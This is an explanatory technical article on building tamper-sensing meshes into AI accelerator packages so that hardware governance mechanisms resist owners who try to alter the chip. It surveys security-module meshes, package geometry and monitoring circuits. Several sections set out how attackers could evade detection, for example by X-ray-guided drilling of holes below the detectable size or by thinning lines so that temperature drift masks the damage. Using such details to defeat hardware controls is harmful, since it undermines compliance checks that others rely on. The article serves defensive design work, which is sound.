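# Tamper-sensing meshes built into the packages of AI accelerators

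## What is a tamper-sensing mesh, and where could one go in an AI accelerator package?

A tamper-sensing mesh is a dense pattern of fine conductive lines that covers a surface and carries a small electrical signal. A circuit behind the surface measures the lines continuously. Drilling, cutting or grinding through the mesh breaks a line or changes its electrical properties, and the circuit raises an alarm. The best-known use is in hardware security modules, the sealed computers that banks and governments use to store cryptographic keys and check bank PINs.

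AI accelerators are the processors that companies use to train and run AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by Nvidia. An accelerator leaves the factory as a package, a flat assembly of several pieces of silicon on a small laminated board. Some proposals for governing AI would have the chip record how its owner uses it, or block certain uses, and they work only if the owner cannot alter the hardware. A mesh built into the package is one possible protection, but it would be difficult to build in because it would have to cover surfaces that about a thousand watts of heat and thousands of electrical connections pass through.

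### The chain in a hardware security module

Early security modules had little more than switches on the lid. Opening the case cut power to the memory that held the keys, according to *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*. The switches did nothing if someone cut through the casing. Manufacturers next set the electronics in solid epoxy, and then added a barrier that detects damage. In *Tech Digest, Vol 70, Issue 1*, Arnold (2020), a member of the IBM team that designs these modules, dates IBM's first product with this kind of packaging to 1989.

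The IBM 4765, a cryptographic coprocessor on a card that plugs into a server, is a later and better documented example. IBM places the security boundary at the outer surface of a sealed module on the card. The module met the highest level (Level 4) of FIPS 140-2, the US government standard for cryptographic hardware. In *Tamper Proof, Tamper Evident Encryption Technology*, Isaacs, Morris and colleagues describe the protection as a sensor mesh with monitoring circuitry, and say that any attempt at physical access would leave the module useless.

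W. L. Gore & Associates made the mesh for IBM as an envelope of flexible polymer sheet with printed conductors. In *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*, Immler, Obermaier and colleagues (2019) took apart a piece of it and found four layers. Two layers carry diagonal lines about as wide as the gaps between them. Vias (vertical conductors through the layers) near the edge of the sheet connect the lines on one of these layers to those on the other. The other two layers cover the openings that the diagonal lines leave. Their zig-zag lines are wider than the gaps between them, and the lines on one layer run exactly along the gaps of the other. On the most sensitive layer, the lines are at most 300 µm apart.

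IBM wrapped this sheet around the electronics to block every angle of approach, then potted the whole assembly in opaque resin. The sheet's layers separate easily, so peeling it away tears the conductors, which an attacker needs to keep intact. *Tamper Resistance* reports that the resin in the earlier IBM 4758 was chemically similar to the sheet, which made it hard for someone cutting inwards even to find the conductors.

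The monitor circuit sits inside the envelope, so an attacker must get through the mesh to reach it. It continuously measures the resistance of the lines. When a line opens, the circuit triggers the tamper response, which here erases the keys. IBM kept those keys in volatile memory, which loses its contents without power. An attacker could read a permanent memory at leisure with the device switched off. Volatile memory needs a battery, which has to power both the memory and the monitor circuit from the factory onwards, including during shipping and storage. If the battery runs down, the keys are lost.

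This makes the module difficult to ship and operate. Immler and colleagues report that manufacturers typically ship such devices by priority freight in insulated boxes with gel packs, because heat, cold or vibration can set off a false alarm. The 4765 is specified to operate only between +10 °C and +35 °C. Anderson's chapter mentions modules bought on eBay that were dead on arrival, and describes the general problem as a trade-off between false alarms and missed alarms. This trade-off would be harder in an accelerator package, because its temperature changes by more than 25 °C whenever a heavy workload starts or stops.

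The GORE envelope is no longer available. Immler and colleagues described the approach in 2019 as formerly widespread but now discontinued, and they had already seen a risk in depending on one specialised supplier. Tamper-responding modules did not disappear with it. *Certificate #4558*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes the later IBM 4770 as having a "secured tamper responding hardware boundary" at Level 4, with a sunset date of 21 September 2026. Arnold says that IBM's modules of 2020 were quite different from the 4758. Anyone who wants a mesh now has to find another way to manufacture it. Immler and colleagues used ordinary flexible printed circuits and made 115 covers. Package makers could instead use the fine copper lines they already pattern in every substrate they build.

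Those 115 covers also worked without a battery. When the device starts, a circuit under the cover checks the lines for breaks and short circuits, then measures the tiny capacitances between them. Manufacturing leaves these slightly different in every cover, and the circuit derives a cryptographic key from the differences. This is called a physically unclonable function, or PUF. Damage to the cover changes the capacitances, so the circuit can no longer produce the key needed to decrypt the data inside. *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (2025) treats continuously powered envelopes as the older method and counts the owner's ability to switch the device off completely as an advantage of the newer one.

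A PUF is slower to react, though. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that deriving the key might take seconds, while active sensing might take closer to a millisecond, and they suggest using both. Immler and colleagues do this by having separate detectors take over once the device is running.

### An accelerator package from circuit board to cooler

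Nvidia's B200, which data centres installed in large numbers in 2025, is a useful example. It holds two compute dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and it can give off up to 1,200 W of heat, according to Petrie and Aarne. Nvidia does not publish a full mechanical drawing, so some of the dimensions below are typical of packages in this class rather than measurements of the B200.

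Several thousand solder balls, each around half a millimetre across, join the bottom of the package to the circuit board and carry all the package's power and signals. The compute dies run at less than one volt, so supplying 1,200 W means passing more than a thousand amperes through the solder balls.

The organic substrate sits above the solder balls. It is a laminated board one to two millimetres thick, with a stiff glass-fibre core and thin layers of insulating film and copper on both sides, commonly 14 to 22 copper layers in total. It connects the widely spaced solder balls to the much more closely spaced contacts on the silicon. As a round figure, its edge is 80 mm long.

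The interposer is the thin, finely wired layer that connects the compute dies and the memory, which sit side by side on it. It rests on the substrate on a bed of smaller solder bumps. In the B200 it consists of an organic wiring layer with small silicon bridges embedded where the connections are densest. It covers roughly 2,800 mm², a little under half the area of an 80 mm square. Underfill, an epoxy loaded with fine mineral particles, fills the gap of less than a tenth of a millimetre between the interposer and the substrate, and the even narrower gap between the dies and the interposer. The epoxy keeps the solder joints from cracking as the parts expand at different rates.

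The compute dies and HBM stacks form the next layer. Each compute die is close to the largest size that a chip factory can print in one exposure, which is 26 by 33 mm. The dies lie face down, with their transistors and wiring towards the interposer and their bare silicon backs towards the cooler. The HBM stacks stand along two opposite sides, and each is about 10 by 11 mm and 0.7 mm tall. In the B200, each stack contains eight memory dies on top of a base die.

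A stiffener ring, a metal frame glued around the edge of the substrate, keeps the assembly flat. Some large packages also have a lid, a metal plate over the whole top. Nvidia has shown the B200 without a lid, with the backs of its dies exposed inside the ring. A thermal material fills the microscopic gaps between the silicon (or the lid) and the cold plate, a metal block with liquid running through it. The cold plate is part of the server and comes off for repairs, so it cannot be part of a permanent seal.

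### The six faces of a secure volume

A mesh must completely enclose the space it protects, called the secure volume here, because an attacker can enter through any uncovered side. In a package 80 mm square and about 3 mm tall, the top and bottom measure 6,400 mm² each, while the four sides together measure 960 mm², about 7 per cent of the total surface.

| Face | Part of the package that could carry the mesh | What has to get through |
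|---|---|---|
| Bottom | Organic substrate, in one or more of its copper layers | Power, ground and data for thousands of solder balls |
| Top | Lid, or a thin layer on the backs of the dies | Up to 1,200 W of heat |
| Two sides next to the HBM stacks | Stiffener ring, a via fence in the substrate, or conductors near the underfill | No power or data, but the mesh must cross the joints between parts |
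| Two sides next to the compute dies | The same parts | The same joints |

The bottom face looks like the most natural place for a mesh, since the substrate is already a stack of patterned copper. However, each of the package's thousands of power and signal connections needs a gap in the mesh. The top face has no connections, but anything covering it lies in the path of the heat leaving the chip.

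The sides of the package are small, but no existing part is an obvious place for their mesh. A solid metal ring or lid cannot act as a sensor by itself, because it conducts everywhere and a small hole hardly changes its resistance. It would need an insulating layer with a separate pattern of lines on top. In the substrate, rows of closely spaced vias joined into a monitored loop could form a wall, known as a via fence. A line of glue separates the substrate from the ring, and another may separate the ring from the lid. IBM could avoid most such seams by folding one continuous sheet around the module, but a factory assembles a package from rigid parts, so the mesh on one part has to make electrical contact with the mesh on the next.

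The monitor circuit could be a block on a compute die or a small separate die beside it, as long as it is inside the secure volume and connects to the mesh on every face. The package has almost no room for a battery, but Petrie and Aarne allow for one either inside or outside the enclosure. An outside battery is less of a weakness than it seems if the response to tampering is key erasure, because disconnecting the battery erases the keys. Permanently disabling the chip, however, takes energy at the moment of the attack, so some energy would have to be stored inside.

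### Package mesh, die shield and enclosure

Smartcard chips often have a mesh in the die's top metal layer. This mesh is far finer than anything in a package and protects the wiring directly beneath it. An accelerator die lies face down, so the mesh would face the interposer and leave the back of the die, which faces the cooler, unprotected. It also would not cover the memory stacks or the wires that lead to them.

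Data that crosses the security boundary must be encrypted to stop the owner from reading or changing it. Placing the boundary at the package rather than the die keeps the HBM inside, so the traffic between the die and its memory doesn't need encryption. Petrie and Aarne made a rough estimate of the computing power that encryption would take on the H100, an earlier Nvidia accelerator, assuming about 75 operations per byte. Encrypting the HBM traffic, some 3 terabytes a second, would take the equivalent of about 11 per cent of the H100's computing power. Encrypting the traffic on NVLink, which connects it to neighbouring accelerators, would take about 3 per cent, and the ordinary PCIe connection about 0.5 per cent. Dedicated circuits could lower all three figures.

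Enclosures around a circuit board, a server tray or a whole rack have space for batteries and extra sensors, and a third party could fit them to existing accelerators. But they also enclose parts that fail. Petrie and Aarne point out that the more accelerators an enclosure holds, the likelier it is that one will need repair, and for security it would be best never to reopen the enclosure. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run suffered 466 interruptions in 54 days, and Meta attributed 78 per cent of the unexpected ones to confirmed hardware problems. A seal around only the accelerator package would leave cables, fans, network cards and cold plates as accessible as they are now, and technicians replace the package whole rather than open it.

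The drawback is that a package mesh depends on the manufacturer, because nobody can add one to a B200 that is already in a data centre. Petrie and Aarne guess that adding new hardware to all leading accelerator designs would take one to four years, and that older accelerators would then need another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of frontier AI development. A package mesh is new hardware of this kind, so by their estimate the whole process would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day the manufacturer starts work.

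### Why AI governance proposals want one

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), written for ARIA, a British research funding agency, makes the fullest case for such protection. It starts from the premise that rival states may want to limit dangerous AI development but will not commit to limits without proof that the others comply, and that no inspector exists whom all of them would trust with their secrets. It therefore proposes flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, in which the hardware itself would check compliance.

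The design has two parts. The first is a guarantee processor, which sits between the AI chip and the outside world and monitors the data and instructions that pass in either direction. It can sign statements about them, for example that a developer trained a model with less than a stated amount of computation, without revealing the model. It can also enforce rules, such as not running unless it has received an update in the past three months. The second part is a secure enclosure around the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor.

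The first part is of little use without the enclosure. An owner with the right tools could reset the counter that records how much computation has run, or disconnect the guarantee processor from the chip it is meant to monitor. Worse, the owner could copy the signing key and produce false statements that look genuine. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that this differs greatly from ordinary chip security, which mostly protects a device's user from somebody else. Here the user may be the attacker, with legal possession of the hardware, as much time as needed and perhaps thousands of identical samples to practise on.

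Hardware security modules are closer to this situation than most devices. Banks adopted them partly because they feared their own staff, and *Tamper Resistance* identifies the maintenance engineer as the difficult opponent, someone who can disable a sensor on one visit and take the keys on the next. That experience is a reason to seriously consider a mesh, but it does not show how well one would resist a government. Petrie and Aarne think that nation-states can probably compromise even the best current enclosures.

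### Tamper evidence and tamper response

O'Gara and colleagues define a tamper-evident measure as one that lets an inspector notice tampering quickly and cheaply but does not prevent it. A tamper-respondent measure acts when it detects tampering, for example by deleting keys. A governance scheme's choice between them depends on what the chips' owner has to fear.

A covert adversary will cheat only if it expects to go undetected. Petrie and Aarne put companies under domestic regulation in this group and cite Volkswagen as a precedent, where dozens of employees were involved in modifications that let its cars falsely pass emissions tests. The group also includes states that secretly break a treaty while claiming to honour it. Evidence of tampering is enough to deter a covert adversary, provided that somebody inspects the chips. An overt adversary doesn't mind being discovered. A state that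 leaves a treaty with a hundred thousand accelerators loses nothing if inspectors find a broken seal, so the only useful protection is one that disables the chips before anyone can remove their restrictions.

There are simpler ways than a mesh to obtain evidence of tampering, which bears on whether a mesh belongs in the package. For their first development project, Petrie and Aarne recommend seals, locks and cameras, some borrowed from nuclear monitoring, which they think a team could adapt to data centres within one to three years. A mesh can also supply evidence, and without an inspector on site. Each accelerator could regularly send a signed message that its enclosure is intact, and a missing message would prompt a visit. But the stronger argument for the extra trouble of a mesh is that it can trigger a response, such as disabling the chip, which a camera can't do.

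The response to tampering must also fit the aim. Erasing keys protects secrets and stops the chip from signing statements that others will believe, but it does not by itself stop the chip from computing. For that, the erased key would have to unlock something the accelerator cannot run without, such as its firmware, and Petrie and Aarne observe that a single leaked copy of that firmware could then revive every disabled device. Physically destroying the chip avoids this problem. One method they describe scatters thousands or millions of antifuses through the chip. These are tiny elements that a high voltage permanently connects, and the chip works only while they are in the right pattern. They judge this method highly effective but unsuitable for existing hardware, because designers must build it in from the start. That drawback matters little for a package mesh, which needs the manufacturer's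 cooperation anyway. Capacitors that discharge a destructive voltage into the chip would be easier to add to existing designs.

If an alarm destroys the accelerator, a false alarm is no longer just a nuisance. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even a low rate per chip adds up across a cluster. If each mesh gave one false alarm in a hundred years, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, about the size they associate with frontier training, would lose a thousand a year, or nearly three a day. A bank with a dozen security modules can tolerate a false-alarm rate that would be unacceptable in a cluster of that size.

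### What is known about accelerators on the market

Public sources don't establish whether any accelerator now on sale has a tamper-sensing mesh in its package, but the limited evidence suggests that none does. Nvidia's confidential computing feature encrypts work on its GPUs and lets users verify the software they run. According to Petrie and Aarne, as of April 2025 Nvidia did not claim that this feature could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. They discuss a chip-level enclosure as a change manufacturers could make in future designs. O'Gara and colleagues wrote in May 2025 that existing anti-tamper techniques still lacked extensive testing on the kind of high-performance chip used for AI training, and that much of the research concerned smartcards and microcontrollers, which draw a tiny fraction of the power.

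None of this rules out an unannounced mesh, since makers of security hardware seldom publish how their protection works. But a secret mesh would be of little use for a treaty. Petrie and colleagues want the whole flexHEG design open to inspection, because a state that cannot examine the protection on its rival's chips has no reason to rely on it.

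## How fine must the lines be to catch a drilled hole?

Finer lines catch smaller holes. The usual measure is the detectable hole diameter, the diameter of the smallest hole that must sever at least one line wherever it is drilled. Immler and colleagues derive it from the line width w, assuming that the gaps are as wide as the lines. The detectable diameter is 3w for a single layer and 2w if a second layer of lines covers the gaps in the first.

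### From line width to hole diameter

In a single layer of straight, parallel lines, a round hole severs a line only if it spans the line's full width. The largest hole that severs no line is centered in a gap and stops just short of the outer edges of the lines on either side. If the lines and gaps all have width w, those edges are 3w apart, so a hole at least 3w in diameter severs a line wherever it falls. If the gaps have a different width s, the minimum diameter is 2w + s.

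A second layer with the same pattern, shifted sideways so that its lines lie over the gaps in the first, leaves no gaps when seen from above. A hole does the least damage when it is centred on the boundary between a line on one layer and its neighbour on the other. There it can cut into both lines without severing either until it is 2w across. If the layers are misaligned, this limit grows by the size of the error.

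A smaller hole may still sever a line by chance. On a single layer, a hole of diameter 2w placed at random has an even chance of severing a line, while a hole narrower than w cannot. But an attacker can use X-rays to aim the hole. Immler and colleagues X-rayed their own mesh with a machine designed for inspecting circuit boards, and the lines showed up clearly through a solid copper shield. The mesh should therefore be designed for the worst case, in which the hole is placed to avoid severing a line.

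The cover they drilled has lines and gaps of 100 µm on each of two sensing layers, so a 300 µm hole should always cut at least one line on each layer. Holes of this size did so in their tests. With a 330 µm drill bit, slightly wider than 3w, they cut two neighbouring lines on one layer with a single hole, as the derivation predicts for a hole centred on a gap.

Both rules count only complete breaks. A hole just below the limit leaves a sliver of metal along the edge of each line, and current still flows through it. A monitor circuit that measures resistance could in principle detect the narrowing, but the effect is very small in a long line. For example, if a hole halves the width of a ten-metre line over a length of 0.2 mm, the resistance of that short stretch doubles, but the line's total resistance rises by only about 0.002 per cent. Because the rules assume a complete break, their limits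 hold even for a crude monitor, and a more sensitive one could detect smaller holes.

Narrow lines also make partial damage easier to notice. A tool of a given size removes a larger share of a narrow line than of a wide one, according to the IBM patent application *Multi-Layer Stack with Embedded Tamper-Detect Protection* (Busby, Isaacs and Santiago-Fernandez, 2017). A 100 µm hole removes less than a third of the width of a 350 µm line, but it can sever a 100 µm line.

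The rules apply to round holes, not long, thin slots. If the lines are straight and parallel, a slot running in the same direction can pass between two of them without touching either. *Tamper respondent enclosure* (MacPherson, 1999), a W. L. Gore & Associates patent, describes two solutions. Earlier designs added a second layer, while MacPherson's design bends the lines into a sawtooth so that a slot of any length has to cross one. Bent lines are no harder to print than straight ones, so a package mesh could use the same pattern.

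### What existing meshes would catch

One of the few written rules on line width comes from the payment card industry's confidential 2013 test requirements for card terminals, quoted by Immler and colleagues. It sets both the width and the spacing of the lines at 6 mil (thousandths of an inch), or about 150 µm. Immler and colleagues convert this to a detectable hole diameter of 300 µm, assuming that a second layer covers the gaps. With uncovered gaps, it would be about 450 µm.

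Jan Sebastian Götte's *Tamper-Sensing Meshes in the Wild* (2026), the broadest survey of real devices, covers about 30 devices with meshes. Most of the meshes used ordinary rigid or flexible circuit boards with features of 0.5 mm or larger.

| Mesh | Line width | Detectable diameter, gaps covered (2w) | Detectable diameter, gaps visible (3w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment-terminal test requirement | about 150 µm | about 300 µm | about 450 µm |
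| GORE envelope | 250 to 500 µm, depending on the source | 0.5 to 1 mm | does not apply |
| HP Atalla module | 1 mm | 2 mm | 3 mm |
| Flexible-circuit cover | 100 µm | 200 µm | 300 µm |
| IBM patent application | 30 to 70 µm | 60 to 140 µm | 90 to 210 µm |
| Most devices in Götte's survey | 0.5 mm or more | 1 mm or more | 1.5 mm or more |

Sources disagree on the GORE envelope's detectable hole diameter. Immler and colleagues put it at around 300 µm because the envelope's line width and spacing are "in the same range", but by their own rule, 300 µm lines with covered gaps would give 600 µm. Elsewhere they report that a piece of the envelope has lines five times coarser than those of their 100 µm cover, which would give 1 mm. An example in MacPherson's patent has 250 µm lines and equal gaps covered by a second layer, which gives 500 µm. The envelope's two extra layers of diagonal lines would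 catch some of the holes that the other two miss, so the real figure may be lower than the table suggests, but 300 µm still looks optimistic.

The Atalla module, a bank security module that HP sold, shows that certification depends little on fine lines. Its mesh is a single loop with 1 mm lines and gaps, yet one version met Level 4 of FIPS 140-2, the same level as IBM's modules. The only apparent difference Immler and colleagues found between the Level 3 and Level 4 versions is that the Level 4 module also erases its keys if the temperature leaves a set range.

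In the IBM application, Busby and colleagues propose lines 30 to 70 µm wide, compared with 350 µm or more for conventional lines. They chose the narrower widths to match the smallest intrusion tools then available. The application doesn't show that IBM ever sold a mesh this fine.

IBM had come fairly close with a much older enclosure, described by MacPherson, that wrapped the circuit card in a tight coil of insulated wire about 90 µm thick. If neighbouring turns touched, the detectable diameter would have been around 180 µm, smaller than for the printed tracks in MacPherson's own patent. But printed sheets were far easier to make. Each wrapped card needed a kilometre or more of wire, which often broke during winding, and MacPherson reports that many enclosures had to be scrapped.

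### Why 300 µm became the target

For their own cover, Immler and colleagues considered only holes of at least 300 µm. They based this limit on the payment industry's rule and on existing products. They knew of no commercial mesh designed to catch smaller holes, and one discontinued housing had been advertised as detecting 500 µm drills. *Protective sheath for embedded systems*, published by Fraunhofer, the German research organisation that employed several of the team, also gives 300 µm for a protective foil. It comes from the same research programme, so it adds little independent support.

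The other arguments concern the tools, and nearly all of them depend on the depth of the enclosure. Circuit-board drills are widely available in diameters down to 100 µm, but a drill can cut only to a depth of about 15 times its diameter. A 300 µm drill therefore reaches 4.5 mm at best. In the test design, the outside of the cover was 7.4 mm from the circuit board, so an attacker would have needed a drill of about 500 µm to reach the board.

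Probing needles have a similar limit. Their tips can be as fine as 1 µm, but the tip is short and sits on a much thicker shaft. Immler and colleagues cite a commercial needle with a 500 µm shaft, and the hole would have to be wider still to let it in at a slight angle. Lasers leave tapered holes, wider at the top than at the bottom. Immler and colleagues assumed, in the attacker's favor, that a laser could cut a hole as narrow as the material is thick. Their cover is 243 µm thick, so the hole would still be at least 243 µm wide.

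Certification evaluators award points for the whole effort needed to extract something useful, so a hole alone does not count as a successful attack. In these enclosures the target is usually a chip inside its own plastic package. Immler and colleagues thought that removing this plastic through a 300 µm hole several millimetres deep would be impractical, and that an attacker would need either several such holes or a single one 3 to 6 mm across.

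For a deep enclosure, it is reasonable to argue that a mesh that catches 300 µm holes is fine enough, because any smaller hole would be too narrow for the available tools to reach the target. Götte's survey suggests that many manufacturers accept much wider holes.

### Why an accelerator package needs a smaller figure

An accelerator package is about 3 mm tall. At the same 15-to-1 depth-to-diameter ratio, a 200 µm drill could pass through it, and a 300 µm drill could reach 1.5 times the package's height. So the tools no longer limit the attacker in the way the 300 µm convention assumes.

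An attacker can remove material outside the mesh without touching a line, so the narrow part of the hole only has to run from the mesh to the target, a shorter distance than the height of the package. With a mesh on the backs of the dies, the wiring at the bottom of an HBM stack is about 0.7 mm away. At the same depth-to-diameter ratio, reaching that depth would take a 47 µm drill, finer than the 100 µm bits that are easy to buy. The upper dies in the stack are much closer to the mesh. An attacker drilling from below has to get through an organic substrate 1 to 2 mm thick, and a 100 µm drill can cut 1.5 mm deep.

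The drill ratio comes from circuit boards, so it suits the substrate better than it suits silicon, which is hard and brittle. An attacker would be more likely to use other tools on the die side. Even so, every argument that depended on depth is weaker in a package. A needle with a short tip may not need to get its shaft through the hole. A laser no longer has to cut through 243 µm of cover, since Immler and colleagues show one piercing a 50 µm polyimide film in an ordinary manufacturing process. By their one-to-one assumption, a hole through a layer that thin could be 50 µm wide. Wiring directly behind the mesh is much more exposed than wiring several hundred micrometres away.

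An attacker also wouldn't have to open a plastic package around each chip, because the dies in an accelerator are already bare. This removes one reason for needing a hole several millimetres wide. A very narrow hole would still expose only a few wires at a time, which may be of little use against a memory bus with more than a thousand data lines but could be enough to interfere with a single control signal.

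The 300 µm convention is therefore too loose for a package. A reasonable first target is to catch every 100 µm hole, because that is the smallest drill size that is easy to obtain. That requires lines no wider than 50 µm if a second layer covers the gaps, or 33 µm if not. Where important wiring lies within a few tens of micrometres of the mesh, a safer target would be holes of 20 to 30 µm, which 10 µm lines would catch. These figures follow from the geometry and from what is known about the tools, but no published test establishes them for an accelerator.

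### What package makers can print

Even the first target would be hard to meet with the printing methods used for traditional meshes. e2ip's *Screen Printing Tamper Proofing Circuits Datasheet* (2022) lists a minimum width of 130 µm for lines and gaps in silver ink on plastic film, and recommends 250 µm. Flexible printed circuits can have much finer lines. Immler and colleagues reported in 2019 that some manufacturers would make them as narrow as 25 µm.

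Wiring in chip packages is finer still. The trade publication Semiconductor Engineering puts wiring on conventional circuit boards at 20 to 30 µm. It reports that redistribution layers, the thin wiring layers in fan-out packages and organic interposers, have reached 2 µm lines and gaps in production and 1 µm in research. SHIELD USA, a research programme led by Arizona State University (ASU) and the packaging company Deca Technologies, aims to go from 2 µm to 0.5 µm on organic substrates with a moulded core, according to ASU's *Building an innovative and robust domestic advanced packaging ecosystem*.

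Fine wiring layers in the organic substrate of a large processor have lines roughly 10 µm wide. Silicon interposers use the same kind of lithography as chips and can have lines 1 µm wide or less. Both figures are round numbers for the type of process rather than any manufacturer's specification.

| Process | Line width | Gaps covered (2w) | Gaps visible (3w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen-printed film, finest | 130 µm | 260 µm | 390 µm |
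| Flexible circuit, finest | 25 µm | 50 µm | 75 µm |
| Conventional circuit board | 20 to 30 µm | 40 to 60 µm | 60 to 90 µm |
| Organic substrate | about 10 µm | about 20 µm | about 30 µm |
| Redistribution layer, in production | 2 µm | 4 µm | 6 µm |
| Redistribution layer, in research | 1 µm | 2 µm | 3 µm |
| SHIELD USA target | 0.5 µm | 1 µm | 1.5 µm |
| Silicon interposer | 1 µm or less | 2 µm or less | 3 µm or less |

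Every process in the table except screen printing meets the 100 µm target, even with visible gaps. Organic substrates would meet it even if their makers could do no better than the coarsest conventional circuit board, at 30 µm. A single layer would then catch every hole of 90 µm or more. With the usual lines of roughly 10 µm, it would catch holes as small as about 30 µm, a tenth of the width that the 300 µm convention requires.

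A designer would have good reason not to use the finest lines available. Immler and colleagues could have bought 25 µm lines but chose 100 µm, because over a large area narrow lines are more likely to contain a manufacturing defect that breaks a line or joins two together. A mesh has to fill the whole area, whereas a signal layer can have empty space around its wiring. Finer lines must therefore be longer, which leaves more places for a defect. Covering an 80 mm square substrate once takes about 107 m of copper with 30 µm lines and equal gaps, 320 m at 10 µm, and 1.6 km at 2 µm, as much as in IBM's old wire-wound enclosures. Semiconductor Engineering reports that manufacturers already have trouble keeping fine lines uniform across large panels.

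The best choice is therefore the widest line that meets the target, probably 10 to 30 µm for the substrate. Finer processes would still be available if needed. A precise monitor could also allow wider lines. *High Fidelity Security Mesh Monitoring using Low-Cost, Embedded Time Domain Reflectometry* (Götte and Scheuermann, 2025) proposes a monitor that makes cheap standard circuit boards usable as meshes, in place of the usual specially made materials.

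The substrate and interposer can carry fine enough lines, but the lid and stiffener ring might not, because they do not go through a fine-line printing process. If a manufacturer added their lines in screen-printed ink, an attacker could drill a hole several times wider through the top of the package than through the bottom without being detected, and so would choose the top. An attacker could also use the openings that the substrate's mesh leaves for power and signals. If a solder ball's connection needs an opening 100 µm across, making the surrounding lines 2 µm wide instead of 10 µm does not close it.

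## How does the monitor notice a cut, thinned or bridged line?

The hole sizes in the previous section apply to holes that sever a line completely, but a tool may only thin a line, or leave a scrap of metal that bridges two neighbours. Whether the monitor circuit detects this damage depends on whether it measures the resistance of the lines, the capacitance between them, or the echoes of a short pulse travelling along them. All three methods detect a severed line easily, but a thinned line is much harder to detect, mainly because the temperature of an accelerator package changes so much.

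### Resistance

The simplest monitor passes a small current through a line and compares the voltage with two fixed limits. If the line breaks, its resistance rises and the voltage goes above the upper limit. If something bridges two parts of the line, the current takes a shorter path, so the resistance and voltage fall. Thales' *Mesh Sensor* is a commercial monitor of this kind that chip designers can build into their own chips. It checks 16 lines in turn, with a high and a low alarm for each, and detects a fault within 100 µs.

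For example, a mesh might cover 70 × 70 mm, most of an 80 mm package, with a single copper line 10 µm wide and 10 µm thick that runs back and forth with 10 µm gaps. Each pass takes up 20 µm, so the line makes 3,500 passes and is 245 m long. Its resistance is ρL/(wt), or about 42 kΩ, where ρ is the resistivity of copper (1.72 × 10⁻⁸ Ω·m at room temperature) and L, w and t are the line's length, width and thickness.

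If a tool nicks the line and halves its width over 5 µm, the resistance of that stretch doubles, which adds about 1 mΩ to the total. But copper's resistance also rises by about 0.39 per cent per degree, so warming the mesh by 1 °C adds about 160 Ω, nearly 200,000 times as much as the nick.

Much worse damage is also hard to detect. A 29 µm hole centred on a gap, just under the 30 µm limit for a single layer, leaves a sliver of copper half a micrometre wide on each of the two neighbouring lines. Together the slivers add only about 0.06 Ω of resistance because they are so short. A bridge between neighbouring passes lets the current skip up to two passes, or 140 mm of line, which lowers the resistance by up to 24 Ω.

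| Damage | Change in resistance | Temperature change with an effect of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| Line severed | Circuit opens | None |
| Width halved over 5 µm | +0.001 Ω | 0.000005 °C |
| Two lines reduced to 0.5 µm slivers | +0.06 Ω | 0.0004 °C |
| Neighbouring passes bridged | −24 Ω at most | 0.15 °C |

If the package warms by 50 °C under a heavy workload, the line's resistance rises by about 8 kΩ. A monitor with fixed limits has to allow for that rise, so it would detect only a cut line, not a thinned or bridged one. A temperature sensor on the die could correct for most of the change, but an error of 0.1 °C would still leave 16 Ω uncorrected.

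### Bridge circuits and matched lines

A bridge circuit cancels the effect of temperature changes shared by the whole mesh. In a Wheatstone bridge, four resistors form a square. The monitor applies a voltage V across two opposite corners and measures the voltage between the other two. This output is zero when all four resistances are equal, so it stays at zero if they all rise by the same amount. If one resistance rises from R to R + ΔR, the output is about VΔR/(4R). In an IBM patent, Doyle, Kuczynski and colleagues make the four resistors from regions of a resistive coating over the chips on a circuit board. The coating is opaque to X-rays, which makes it harder for an attacker to see where to make a hole.

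If the example mesh formed four resistors of 10.5 kΩ each, with 1 V across the bridge, the 5 µm nick would produce about 20 nV. Thermal noise in the resistors is around 10 nV over a one-second measurement, so a monitor that measured for long enough could in principle detect the nick. Uneven heating is a bigger obstacle. If one resistor were 1 °C warmer than the others, the output would be about 1 mV, or about 50,000 times the signal from the nick. The compute dies and memory stacks heat different parts of the package by different amounts, and the pattern changes with the workload.

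Lines that run side by side stay much closer in temperature. *Circuit layouts of tamper-respondent sensors* (Brodsky, Busby and colleagues, 2018), another IBM patent, describes a sensor with identical lines laid in adjacent pairs, and an alarm that is raised when one line differs electrically from the other. If the centre of the package were 10 °C hotter than the edge, neighbouring lines in the example mesh would differ by only about 0.006 °C. With the mesh divided into two such lines, their resistances would differ by about 0.5 Ω. A bridge that removed several ohms from one line would stand out, but the slivers and the nick would not. Alternating which line of the pair lies nearer the centre would cancel most of the remaining difference.

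Comparing neighbours misses damage that affects both lines equally, because that damage also cancels. The 29 µm hole in the table, for example, leaves the same sliver on each side of the gap. A designer would therefore want the monitor to check each line separately as well.

In a third IBM patent, *Tamper-respondent assembly with nonlinearity monitoring*, Busby and Isaacs (2019) propose monitoring the lines for non-linear changes in conductivity. In an undamaged copper line at a steady temperature, doubling the voltage doubles the current. A cracked or badly rejoined line may not follow this pattern, which could help distinguish damage from ordinary warming. The patent does not establish how small a defect the detector would find in a line hundreds of metres long.

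### Zones and resistive materials

Dividing the mesh into zones that the monitor measures separately makes bridges easier to detect. With 16 zones, the number that Thales' block can check, each zone of the example mesh would be about 15 m long and have a resistance of 2.6 kΩ. A bridge that removed 24 Ω would lower the zone's resistance by 0.9 per cent, as much as cooling the zone by 2.3 °C. A monitor with a reasonable temperature sensor could detect that change. If neighbouring lines belong to different zones, a bridge between them is even easier to detect, because it connects two circuits that should be separate.

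Zones also help distinguish tampering from heat. A new workload warms many zones at once, in a pattern that the die's temperature sensors can confirm, while a small hole affects only one or two.

Dividing the mesh into zones does little to help detect nicks. Each zone could be only 1.3 mm long for the 5 µm nick to have as much effect as a 1 °C change, and the mesh would need about 190,000 zones.

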